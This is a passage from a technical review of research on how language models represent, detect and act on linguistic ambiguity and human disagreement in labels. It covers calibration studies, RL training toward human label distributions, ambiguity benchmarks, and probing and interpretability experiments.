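These are Jensen-Shannon divergences, so lower is better. Using stated probabilities roughly halved the divergence on news but reduced it by only 9 to 23% on hate speech. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna was barely closer to the human label distributions than Qwen3-32B on either dataset.

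Hedging could produce some of this gain. But Wang and Li also found that, among sentences that a model called factual, and among those it called opinion, more people agreed with the model when its stated probability was higher. A model that hedged equally on everything would not show this pattern. The pattern did not appear for sentences that the models called mixed, where differences between readers presumably matter most.

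Even an imperfect distribution can be useful. Wang and Li combined the models' output with a small sample of human labels to estimate, for example, how opinionated left-leaning news is compared with centrist news. Using the full probabilities instead of only the top category made the estimates more accurate in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without the human sample to correct the model's errors, the probabilities helped in only five of the nine. The study did not cover NLI, and its results can't be compared with the ChaosNLI scores because the tasks and the numbers of categories and annotators differ.

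### Training and prompting for a better fit

The least invasive remedy is to correct the model's output without changing the model. The emotion study did this by fitting, for each emotion, a conversion from the model's rate of choosing it to the human rate, with the constraint that a higher model rate never converts to a lower human one. The correction reduced the divergence by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% for Llama 3.1, but increased it slightly for Qwen3-8B. All of the corrected models still diverged much more from the human labels than the fine-tuned RoBERTa did. The correction is also specific to the set of emotions, so a new task would need new human labels.

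Fine-tuning on the human distributions has a larger effect, as the earlier results from Kohli showed for a small classifier.

SHALA-LLM applies the same idea to a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, using reinforcement learning. The model states a probability for each label. For every training item, the method samples four such answers and rewards each one according to

reward = H̃(h) · [1 − D(f, h)]

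where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the stated distribution f and the human distribution h, and H̃(h) is the human entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first factor is supposed to make the model learn more from disputed items. Training then makes answers more likely if their reward was above the average for their group of four, and less likely if it was below.

The researchers trained on 65% of the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI and tested on another 20%, about 620 items.

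| Training | Jensen-Shannon distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.603 |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 0.699 |
| Reward for the distribution, without the entropy factor | 0.192 | 0.736 |
| Full SHALA-LLM | 0.181 | 0.768 |

The paper's headline figure, a 62.1% reduction in distance from the human distribution, is relative to the model trained on majority labels. Relative to the untrained model, the reduction is 51.7%. The second row shows that rewarding the majority answer made the model more accurate but moved it further from the human distribution.

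Nearly all of the gain comes from rewarding the distribution. By the paper's formulas, the entropy factor should have very little effect. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. All four answers in a group concern the same item, so they have the same entropy factor. A factor of 0.5, for example, would turn rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, but it would also halve the standard deviation, so the division would give the same results as before. The factor matters only when it is close to zero, as on unanimous items, and the model then learns nothing from them. Each version was trained only once, so the difference between the last two rows may well be chance.

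The untrained model also gave the right answer on only 5% of the items whose majority label was contradiction, and SHALA-LLM raised that to 72%. Some of the improvement in distance must come from correcting this bias, which is unrelated to ambiguity. But the trained model's label distributions stayed close to people's on clear items as well as disputed ones, so it had not simply learned to spread probability across the labels on every item.

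In one of the paper's own examples, SHALA-LLM comes closer than the untrained model to the human label distribution but is still far from it. The premise says that economists tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the hypothesis says that they tired of both. People split 45% for entailment, 17% for neutral and 38% for contradiction, perhaps because many overlooked the mention of data collection. The untrained model gave contradiction a probability of 1. SHALA-LLM gave 0.50 to neutral and 0.30 to contradiction, which leaves 0.20 for entailment. This nearly halves the total variation distance from the human distribution, from 0.62 to 0.33, but the label with the highest probability is the one that people chose least. Assigning one third to each label would have been closer to the human distribution, with a distance of 0.16.

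The method is also not clearly better than older ones. On the MNLI items, its distance of 0.173 is better than the 0.197 that Zhou and colleagues reported four years earlier, but on the SNLI items, its 0.191 is slightly worse than their 0.181.

A third approach gives the model more information about the item. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, put a few of VariErr's expert labels and explanations in the prompt and asked Llama and Mixtral models to estimate the distribution of the 100 ChaosNLI votes. A few explanations significantly improved the estimates, with or without the labels. SHALA-LLM lists this method's distance from the human distributions as 0.208, close to SHALA-LLM's own 0.181, even though the method doesn't require training the language model. The estimated distributions were less dependable as training data. *Seeing the Big through the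 Small* reports partially inconsistent results from fine-tuning smaller models on them, even when the distributions were about equally far from the human ones.

Writing explanations takes experts' time, so *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them. These explanations worked about as well as human ones, with a distance of 0.207, as long as the researchers used human labels to decide which ones to include. When they included one explanation for each of the three labels, the improvement was minor, according to slides from a Lamarr Institute (2025) event. A model can easily produce an argument for any label, but it apparently can't reliably predict which arguments people would find convincing, and a handful of human labels provides that information.

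These methods carry over to new tasks to different degrees. The prompting method worked on datasets without human explanations and on test sets unlike the original one, but it still needed some human labels for each item. On emotion tasks, SHALA-LLM improved on the untrained model by 15% for speech recordings and 32% for GoEmotions. In each case, though, it was trained on part of the same dataset, so the results show that the training procedure transfers, but not that a trained model does.

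The most direct evidence on transfer comes from the shared task. Sorensen and Choi gave their model extra training on more than 40 datasets to give it a general ability to predict disagreement. This training improved their results on irony but made no difference on the other three datasets, where fine-tuning on the task's own labels and showing the model each annotator's earlier answers produced most of the gains.

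## Whether models can name several readings or encode them internally

AmbiEnt includes written-out readings of its ambiguous sentences, so researchers can test directly whether a model can tell what such a sentence might mean. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested language models by asking them to write out the readings, judge statements about human-written readings, and continue the ambiguous sentences.

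### The three AmbiEnt tests

In the first test, the prompt identified the item as ambiguous, gave four worked examples, and requested each interpretation with its label. Three crowdworkers per item checked the answers for 50 items. An answer counted as correct if most workers found every interpretation possible and chose the same labels as the model. GPT-4 was correct on 32% of the items, ChatGPT on 18%, and the other four models on 10% or less. AmbiEnt's rewordings passed a similar check 89.7% of the time. With only 50 items, GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%, which is still far below the rate for AmbiEnt's rewordings.

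The 32% may also overstate how often the model identifies the ambiguity. One premise is "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", and the hypothesis is that he follows his dreams. ChatGPT repeated the premise and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one interpretation and "and therefore does not follow his dreams" for the other. Each addition fits only one reading, since he may be ignoring other advice in order to follow his dreams or ignoring advice to follow them. Workers accepted some answers of this kind, but a model can produce them by adding the hypothesis and its negation to the premise, without finding what makes the premise ambiguous.

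The second test used true-or-false statements about each reading. The table shows how often three of the six models answered correctly.

| Statement about a genuine reading | Correct answer | GPT-4 | FLAN-T5 | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This may mean" | True | 91.6% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| "This does not necessarily mean" | True | 68.8% | 28.2% | 92.1% |
| "This cannot mean" | False | 81.8% | 100.0% | 11.8% |
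| "This can only mean" | False | 9.9% | 11.6% | 19.9% |
| Average | | 63.0% | 56.4% | 55.0% |

GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy, on a test where guessing would give 50%. But it judged all four statements correctly for only 2.5% of the readings, less than the 6.25% expected from guessing. It also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, accepting that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second.

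The errors suggest different causes in different models. LLaMA answered "true" to nearly everything. FLAN-T5 answered as if it only had to judge whether the reading fits the sentence, which gives the right answer for "may" and "cannot" but the wrong one for "not necessarily" and "only". GPT-4 did much the same, though less consistently, so its low score may reflect trouble with words like "only" as much as a failure to recognize the second reading. There is no human score for comparison, because the crowdworkers judged only whether each reading was possible. They accepted 96.7% of the genuine readings, not much more than GPT-4's 91.6% on "may mean". But the models were shown only genuine readings, so GPT-4's score doesn't show that it would have rejected a false one.

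The third test doesn't ask the model about meaning at all. If a model keeps both readings of a sentence open, it should expect continuations that suit either one. For each reading d, Liu and colleagues had the model write 100 one-sentence continuations. They then measured how much less probable those continuations became when the model saw the ambiguous sentence a instead of the reading:

D(P(· | d) ‖ P(· | a)) ≈ (1/100) Σ log [P(c | d) / P(c | a)], summed over the 100 continuations c

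This estimates a KL divergence between distributions over continuations instead of labels. If a continuation has a probability of 0.002 after the reading and 0.001 after the ambiguous sentence, it adds log 2, or 0.69, to the sum. The researchers also computed the divergence for a distractor, made by swapping a noun in the ambiguous sentence, such as "library" for "school". A model passed if the distractor had a larger divergence than every genuine reading.

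FLAN-T5 passed on 81.0% of the sentences, GPT-3 on 75.7%, InstructGPT on 71.4% and LLaMA on 68.9%. Chance is 32.8%, since most sentences have two readings and one distractor. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not be tested because their interfaces did not provide the necessary probabilities. FLAN-T5, the smallest model, gave no correct answers in the first test, so the three tests don't measure the same ability.

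Passing the third test does not require a model to give the readings similar weight. Suppose the model treats the ambiguous sentence as a mixture of two readings, with weight w on the first:

P(c | a) = w · P(c | d₁) + (1 − w) · P(c | d₂)

Then P(c | a) is at least w · P(c | d₁), so the divergence for the first reading is at most −log w. That limit is 0.69 when w is 0.5 and 3.0 when w is 0.05. Swapping a noun often changes what the sentence is about, so the distractor's divergence may well exceed 3.0, and the model would pass even though it had almost ruled out one reading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the distractors may make the test too easy. They also note that the rewordings are often more formal than the original sentences, which can make the test harder because continuations of the rewordings may look unlikely for reasons of style.

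They also tested small classifiers on predicting the exact set of labels for each AmbiEnt item, including the unambiguous ones. One replicated a classifier that Zhou and colleagues had built to predict human label distributions. It predicted the right set for 24.3% of the items, and got both the set and all the rewordings right for only 4.7%. A classifier trained to choose directly among the seven possible sets scored 43.6% and 37.8% on the same two measures. Guessing a set at random would be right 14.3% of the time. The researchers turned the first classifier's probabilities into a set using a cutoff tuned on 100 items, so a poor cutoff could explain part of the difference. Still, its low score on the rewordings resembles that of the invented Model A.

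### Asking whether a sentence is ambiguous

Later studies have mostly asked models the simpler question of whether a sentence is ambiguous. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced AmbAdv, a set of 1,529 sentences based on 40 ambiguous ones. They changed a word or the word order in each original, which sometimes removed the ambiguity. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is still ambiguous if "binoculars" replaces "telescope", because either person could have the binoculars. If "book" replaces "telescope", the only plausible reading is that the woman has the book.

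The study tested four instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each, using eight prompts. The table shows average accuracy by type of ambiguity and results on AmbiEnt. The phonological sentences depend on words or phrases that sound alike, such as "ice cream" and "I scream".

| Model | Syntactic | Lexical | Phonological | AmbiEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.436 | 0.491 | 0.781 | 0.693 |
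| Mistral v0.3 | 0.360 | 0.407 | 0.647 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3 | 0.462 | 0.360 | 0.697 | 0.636 |
| Gemma | 0.525 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.299 |

No model did much better than guessing on the syntactic sentences, about half of which were ambiguous. Gemma scored slightly higher than the others there because it answered "yes" almost every time. If it did the same on the AmbiEnt sentences, its score implies that about 30% of them were ambiguous. A model that always answered "no" would then have scored about 70%, as Mistral and Qwen did. The higher scores in the last two columns are therefore weak evidence that the models could detect ambiguity.

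Karamolegkou and colleagues describe the results as consistent across prompts because accuracy differed by less than 0.1 on average. But Mistral's accuracy on the phonological sentences averaged 0.647 with a spread of 0.197 across prompts, so a single prompt could have made the model look much better or much worse.

Some of the answers scored as errors on the syntactic sentences are also debatable. "The man saw the woman with the book" still has two possible grammatical structures, but the researchers counted it as clear because nobody uses a book to see. A model that called it ambiguous because of its grammar would be marked wrong, although a linguist might agree with it. This problem arises in sentences where a random or rhyming word replaced the original, which are the sentences on which most models did worst.

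When asked for the readings of 120 syntactically ambiguous sentences, only Qwen and Llama gave accurate ones, and only for the original sentences and the versions with synonyms. One incorrect reading was that the telescope saw the man. The models sometimes explained the original sentence instead of the altered one, which suggests that they had memorised a common textbook example.

In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with 2 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences with clear rewordings. One sentence can mean either that the police found a door had no lock or that they found nobody had locked it. The researchers scored ambiguity detection with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to ambiguous and clear sentences, so a model can't score well by always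 giving the same answer.

With a plain yes-or-no prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.6 out of 100, and the other models scored between 35.9 and 54.8. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Adding definitions of the types of ambiguity raised Qwen3-235B's score from 43.1 to 57.7, while asking Gemma2-27B to reason step by step lowered its score from 43.1 to 36.3. DeepSeek-R1 reached 87.0 when the prompt included labelled examples similar to the sentence in question. The two reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous.

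The models did worse at listing the readings. DeepSeek-R1 found 39.7% of the annotators' readings when the prompt only asked what a sentence meant, and 40.3% when the prompt also said that the sentence was ambiguous. With these simple prompts, no model found every reading of even one sentence. The scoring may partly explain such a uniform result, since language models rather than people counted the matches. Missing readings seem to have been a larger problem than the far-fetched meanings that Wu and colleagues attribute to "overthinking", since DeepSeek-R1's scores imply that roughly nine in ten of the readings it gave matched one from the annotators.

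Models often call too many questions ambiguous as well. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten models to judge whether 1,000 questions from AmbigQA were ambiguous. Many questions in this dataset have several answers, depending on what the asker meant. Most models recognised about 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions but did noticeably worse on the clear ones. GPT-4 did the opposite, getting about 90% of the clear questions right but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. This fits its tendency in AmbiEnt to agree that a sentence "can only mean" one thing. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages mainly made them more likely to call a question clear, and did not help them recognise ambiguous ones.

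Models may also call a question ambiguous for different reasons than people do. Su and Cardie took the questions that models had correctly called ambiguous and had GPT-5 classify the explanations. The models attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope, because the answer could be a continent or a single battle. Correctly calling a question ambiguous therefore doesn't prove that a model has found the readings people have in mind.

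*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found several Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models near chance on yes-or-no questions. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 detected 73 to 84% of ambiguous pronouns but answered only 36 to 42% of the clear cases correctly, so its detection rate alone is not good evidence that it can recognize ambiguity.

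The models in these yes-or-no tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to current systems. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) includes newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it measures how they handle ambiguous requests in conversation, not whether they can list the readings.

### Detecting ambiguity with linear probes

A model's internal states may contain information about ambiguity that its answers don't show. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors. They run the model on sentences labelled ambiguous or clear, record the vector h at one layer, and fit a weight for each number in it, w, and a constant, b, so that

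p(ambiguous | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the ambiguous sentences and low for the clear ones. They then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe is accurate, a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector is enough to separate the two groups, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 and Gemma, using 142 variants of the telescope sentence. From the fifth layer on, probes at the last noun or the final punctuation mark were at least 90% accurate. At the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, accuracy reached 85 to 90% from layer 12. The probes were far more accurate than the models' own answers, and the researchers conclude that the models encode information about ambiguity but fail to use it effectively.

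Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for the same information in single neurons, their term for single numbers in the vector. They used AmbigQA and SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on time or place. Each ambiguous question had a clear counterpart. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes clear with "in Russia" at the end. They averaged the vectors over all the tokens of a question, trained each probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each.

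To find the most important neurons, the researchers ranked them by their weight in the probe and added random noise to the top ones until the probe's accuracy collapsed. Adding noise to one neuron was enough to do this in Mistral and Gemma, and Llama took three. The same neurons came up for both datasets. New probes that used only these neurons were almost as accurate as probes that used the whole vector, and they also worked well when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

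The researchers then tried to change the models' behaviour. They took the vectors for ambiguous questions on which a model had abstained, by refusing or asking for clarification, and computed their main difference from the vectors for clear questions. They added this difference to the model's vectors while it processed 500 ambiguous questions that it had answered directly. The table shows the accuracy of the full probes and how often the models abstained after the change, with AmbigQA first and SituatedQA second in each pair of numbers.

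| Model | Key neurons | Probe accuracy | Abstained, key neurons changed | Abstained, all neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3%, 94.1% | 18.0%, 23.8% | 68.8%, 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7%, 95.4% | 52.0%, 50.4% | 62.8%, 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3%, 97.1% | 13.2%, 11.6% | 53.6%, 56.8% |

Reversing the change made the models answer between 17% and 56% of the ambiguous questions they had abstained on. So the change affects whether a model answers, at least in these small models.

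### What the probes may be detecting

A probe can separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones using any feature that differs between the two groups. In AmbAdv, the variants of the telescope sentence are ambiguous if they end in something a person can see through and clear otherwise. A probe at the last noun could therefore succeed by detecting words for optical instruments. Knowing which objects help people see is part of understanding the ambiguity, but a model could encode that knowledge without representing that the sentence has two readings.

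Probes at the first noun and verb were 60 to 70% accurate, which is another reason for caution. In these models, the vector for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the sentence appears only once in the prompt, the vector for "saw" can't depend on whether the sentence will end in "telescope" or "book". The early probes' success must come from something else, such as a difference in how common the two labels were or in the opening words. The 90% accuracy at the last noun is still clearly higher, but it should be compared with 60 to 70% rather than 50%.

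Length is the obvious concern with Zhang and colleagues' data. People made the clear questions by adding details to the ambiguous ones, so the clear questions are usually longer. Averaging over tokens could make length especially easy to detect. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) cites work on "massive activations", extremely large values in a few places in a model's vectors that often occur at the first token. If one neuron has a huge value M there and values near zero everywhere else, its average over T tokens is about M/T. That would be about M/10 for a ten-token question and M/13 for a thirteen-token one, so this neuron's average alone would reveal the question's length.

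This explanation is a conjecture, but it would account for why so few neurons were needed, why the probes were already accurate in the early layers, and why they transferred between two datasets that both made questions clear by adding words. Zhang and colleagues ran their neuron-based classifier on 1,000 mostly clear questions from another dataset, TriviaQA, and it classified 89 to 99% of them correctly. That would be consistent with the length explanation if those questions were fairly long. Researchers could test the conjecture with ambiguous and clear questions of equal length.

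On the Chinese benchmark, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier to separate ambiguous sentences from their rewordings, using only the text and each sentence's length and grammatical features. It was 94.7% accurate, about as good as the probes on AmbigQA. The classifier may have learned something about ambiguity, but it may also have learned how the rewordings differ in style from the originals. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a classifier that sees only the words.

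*Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this comparison for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, rather than for ambiguity. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94.0% accurate, while a classifier based only on word counts reached 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and the word-count classifier to 38.6%. The probe had learned more than the wording, but much of its accuracy on ordinary requests depended on cues that the misleading requests lacked. A similar test for ambiguity could include long ambiguous questions and short clear ones.

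The experiments that changed the models' behaviour are stronger evidence than the probes, because they show an effect on the output. However, the vector difference came from ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and clear ones that it had answered, so the intervention may simply encourage the model to abstain. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions that the model had answered in the same way would remove this problem. The three versions of the intervention changed the key neurons, the 50 or 100 most heavily weighted ones, or all of them. None changed randomly chosen neurons, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to the targeted neurons.

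Even a probe that detected ambiguity perfectly would not identify the readings, because it outputs only the probability that the input is ambiguous. For "John and Anna are married", an output of 0.95 would mean that the sentence is probably ambiguous, not that the model gives either reading a weight of 0.95. It also would not show whether the model represents the reading in which they have different spouses.

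### Features for particular readings

To tell which readings a model represents, researchers need to find something in its internal states that corresponds to each one. Scott and colleagues studied words with two meanings in sentences that make one of them clear, such as "bear" in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. In all three, the vectors for the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more similar in the later ones. But the predictions for the next word differed most in the final layers.

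They also copied the vector for a word from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. Copying late-layer vectors changed the predictions, so the small differences that remained there still mattered. Measuring only the similarity of the late vectors would therefore underestimate how well the model separates the meanings. One of their example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The words up to "bank" are identical, so copying the vector for "bank" could not change anything, and the pair is useful only if the copying happens at a later word. These sentences also settle the meaning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps two meanings active when the context allows both.

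Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, addressed that question with temporarily ambiguous sentences. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, which would make the bill the object of "signed", or with "was", which would make it the subject of a new clause. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, a very small model, and repeated the work on Gemma 2 2B.

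They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers estimated how much switching off each feature would change

m = p(comma) − p("was")

where each term is the model's probability for that next token. They then inspected the texts that activated the selected features most strongly. Some responded to subjects, some to objects and some to the ends of clauses, so they could be matched to one reading or the other. Many others only detected particular words. One responded to "the", which is compatible with both readings but still affected the model's preference.

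On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the interpretable features for each reading were active. To test whether these features influenced Pythia's predictions, the researchers turned up the subject features, turned off the object features and adjusted those for the ends of clauses. "Was" then became more likely than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. This is much better evidence that a model represents two readings than a probe for ambiguity in general, because the features belong to particular readings and changing them shifts the prediction in the expected direction.

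A second method gave a similar result. Hanna and Mueller trained probes on parsed sentences to predict how two words are grammatically related, then applied them to the verb and the final noun. The probes gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. This method comes closer to measuring the weight of each reading, although the probes' probabilities may not match the model's own. Such probes can also miss structure. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they become less accurate when the related words are far apart or deeply nested.

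The evidence on features is also incomplete in other ways. Hanna and Mueller measured how well the selected features reproduced the model's behaviour, with 1 as the ideal score. The scores were 3.48 for sentences like the one about the politician and 0.20 for a second type, so important features were missing from both sets. The ambiguity in these sentences was also temporary. Keeping both readings of an unfinished sentence open helps a model predict the next word, but "John and Anna are married" is already complete, and later text may never show which reading is right.

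A model may also represent two readings without being able to answer questions about them. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", in which someone fed the chicken to the boy, and asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. It answered 71 to 83% of these questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But almost none of the features behind its answers were ones it had used to predict the next word, and changing those earlier features had little effect on the answers. The most influential features favoured "yes" or "no" in general, and some of the "yes" features responded to phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course". Features like these could contribute to the "yes" bias in the ambiguity tests, although Hanna and Mueller did not examine that. Their results suggest how a model might represent both readings while predicting the next word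 but fail to report them when asked.

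## Which readings models act on in parsing, pronouns and requests

Outside of tests, people usually ask a language model to answer a question or carry out a request, and rarely ask it whether a sentence is ambiguous. To respond, the model usually has to pick one reading. Psycholinguistic experiments indicate that people also keep several interpretations open while they process a sentence and later settle on one, as Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) point out in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*. So a single answer that follows one reading doesn't show that a model handles ambiguity worse than a person does. The fair comparison is between a set of the model's answers and the answers of a group of people.

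When a model gives a single answer, it may assign almost no probability to other readings. Or it may assign substantial probability to several readings, while the decoding method (the rule for choosing an output) or the answer format shows only the likeliest. Suppose a model gives two readings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it always outputs the likeliest answer, the second reading never appears. If researchers sample ten answers at a temperature of 1, they will miss the second reading less than 1% of the time. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, they would miss it about 60% of the time. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need the probability of each reading, or many samples drawn without sharpening the distribution.

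### Translating sentences into logic

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had models translate English sentences into logical formulas, each of which has only one meaning. "The boy saw the man with the telescope" has two correct formulas, one in which the boy uses the telescope and one in which the man has it. Other sentences were ambiguous in the scope of "every" and "a", in what a pronoun refers to, or in how "and" and "or" group. The prompt showed how to translate the parts, such as "the boy saw the man" and "the boy with the telescope", but no full sentence of the same kind.

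The models dated from 2022 and 2023 and included GPT-3.5 and Codegen, a family trained on code. On the telescope and scope sentences, no model had both correct formulas among its five most likely outputs. The best result on any type of sentence was 15%, which the 16-billion-parameter Codegen reached on sentences with "and" and "or". In most cases, a model that could produce one formula for a type of sentence never produced the other.

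This result alone can't separate the two explanations. The five outputs were often variants of the same formula, so the other reading could have ranked just below them. The researchers therefore also gave the models both correct formulas and compared their probabilities:

P(first formula) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the lowest probability the model gave any token in the first formula, and b is the lowest for the second. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.10, the first formula gets 0.75. This score doesn't depend on decoding. It was usually close to 0 or 1 on the telescope and scope sentences, which supports the first explanation, that the models held one reading.

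The average was nearer to 0.5 on the pronoun sentences because Codegen-16B strongly favoured one reading in some sentences and the other in the rest, not because it gave both readings similar weight in each sentence. The same could be true of the sentences with "and" and "or", which the researchers left out of their comparison of individual sentences.

For that comparison, three people each judged 80 of the sentences. They all chose the same reading for 42 and disagreed on the other 38. On the telescope type, people clearly preferred one reading for some sentences and the other reading for others, depending on the words. Codegen-16B gave most sentences of this type the same extreme probability. It did the same for the scope sentences, but there it leaned in the same direction as people. With only three judges per sentence, some of the variation in the human scores must be chance, but a model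 with extreme probabilities can't reproduce disagreement on nearly half of the sentences.

The models did better when the prompt contained ten full sentences of the tested type, each paired with one of two kinds of formula. The researchers varied how many of the ten had a given kind, from none to all. For the 2-billion-parameter Codegen on scope sentences, the share of outputs with a given kind rose almost exactly in line with its share of the examples. The examples also overrode the strong preferences the models had shown without them. So the models could write both kinds of formula, and part of the earlier failure may have come from difficulty assembling a formula they hadn't seen.

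However, a model can match the proportions across its outputs without keeping both readings open for each sentence. If three of the ten examples showed the formula for one reading and the model gave that formula a probability of exactly 0.3 every time, a decoder that picks the most likely output would never produce it. The outputs could match the proportions only because the model favored one reading after some prompts and the other reading after others.

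The probabilities are a more direct test. The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the model's probability and the share in the prompt, averaged over all the mixtures. Codegen-16B's error was 0.03 on the scope sentences, 0.06 on "and" and "or", 0.08 on the telescope type and 0.10 on pronouns. The paper describes all of these errors as relatively low, but a model that always answered 0.5 would also have an error of 0.10. The mixed examples therefore worked well for scope but apparently not at all for pronouns. Even where they worked, the model may have been copying a proportion from the prompt, which it could do without detecting that a new sentence has two readings.

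### Pronouns

*Correct-Detect* compares GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with people on 1,930 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The wording favours one person in about half of the sentences, as in "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", and neither in the rest, as in "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter". The question was only about who had done something, but the answer scale mentioned ambiguity, running from "definitely" the first person, through "mostly ambiguous", to "definitely" the second.

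People mostly chose the ends of the scale for clear sentences and moved considerably towards the middle for ambiguous ones. GPT-4o chose "mostly ambiguous" only slightly more often for the ambiguous sentences, and Llama's answers hardly changed. Each model answered every sentence three times, so the researchers could also compare agreement between runs with agreement between people.

| | Identical answers, clear sentences | Identical answers, ambiguous sentences | Drop, in percentage points |
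|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.6% | 9.4% | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 23.6% | 2.1 |

Agreement among people fell four times as much as agreement between GPT-4o's runs, and about six times as much as agreement between Llama's. The contrast is greater in relative terms, since agreement fell by more than half for people and by less than a tenth for the models. A model's level of agreement depends on the sampling temperature, so the change between the two kinds of sentence is more informative than the level.

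This is close to the fair comparison between a set of samples and a group of people, and the models' answers did vary. GPT-4o gave three identical answers to fewer than half of the sentences of either kind. Some of that variation was probably between "definitely" and "probably" for the same person, but it had little to do with whether the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-4o understood the clear sentences about as well as people did. If "probably" counts as correct, it picked the person that the wording favours 79.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for people. Llama did so only 43.1% of the time, so its small drop may partly reflect a failure to use the cues that made those sentences clear.

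The models were also sensitive to the gender of the names and pronouns, which should make no difference. Under the stricter scoring that required "definitely", GPT-4o was right on 52.3% of the clear sentences with male names and pronouns but only 34.9% of those with female ones. The difference for people was less than four percentage points.

### Scope and plurals

Models sometimes prefer the same reading as people, but the match can be a side effect of something simpler. In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) tested seven models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The surface reading of a sentence follows the order of its words. For "Every child climbed a tree", the surface reading is that each child climbed a tree, not necessarily the same one, and the inverse reading is that they all climbed the same tree. For "A child climbed every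 tree", the surface reading is that one child climbed all the trees, and the inverse reading is that different children climbed different trees. The researchers put each sentence after a story that fitted one reading or the other and measured the probability the model assigned to the sentence.

People prefer the surface reading of both "every … a" and "a … every" sentences, and their preference is stronger for "a … every". In English, six of the seven models also preferred the surface reading of "every … a" sentences. For "a … every" sentences, four models significantly preferred the inverse reading and the other three had no clear preference.

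Most models preferred the story in which different children climb different trees, whichever sentence followed it. They may prefer such a story for any sentence containing "every" and "a", regardless of word order. That would explain both results, and it would mean that the models agreed with people on the first type of sentence only by coincidence.

Codegen-16B favored the same readings as people for both orders in the logic test, but this may not be a real counterexample. The formula for the surface reading keeps "every" and "a" in the same order as the sentence, so a model could match people by copying the word order.

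*Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on words like "they" and "it". People are more likely to continue with "they" after "The waiter and the waitress were in the restaurant" than when "customer" replaces "waitress", because a waiter and a waitress have similar roles. All three models had this preference. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "they" was 0.151 with "waitress" and 0.075 with "customer".

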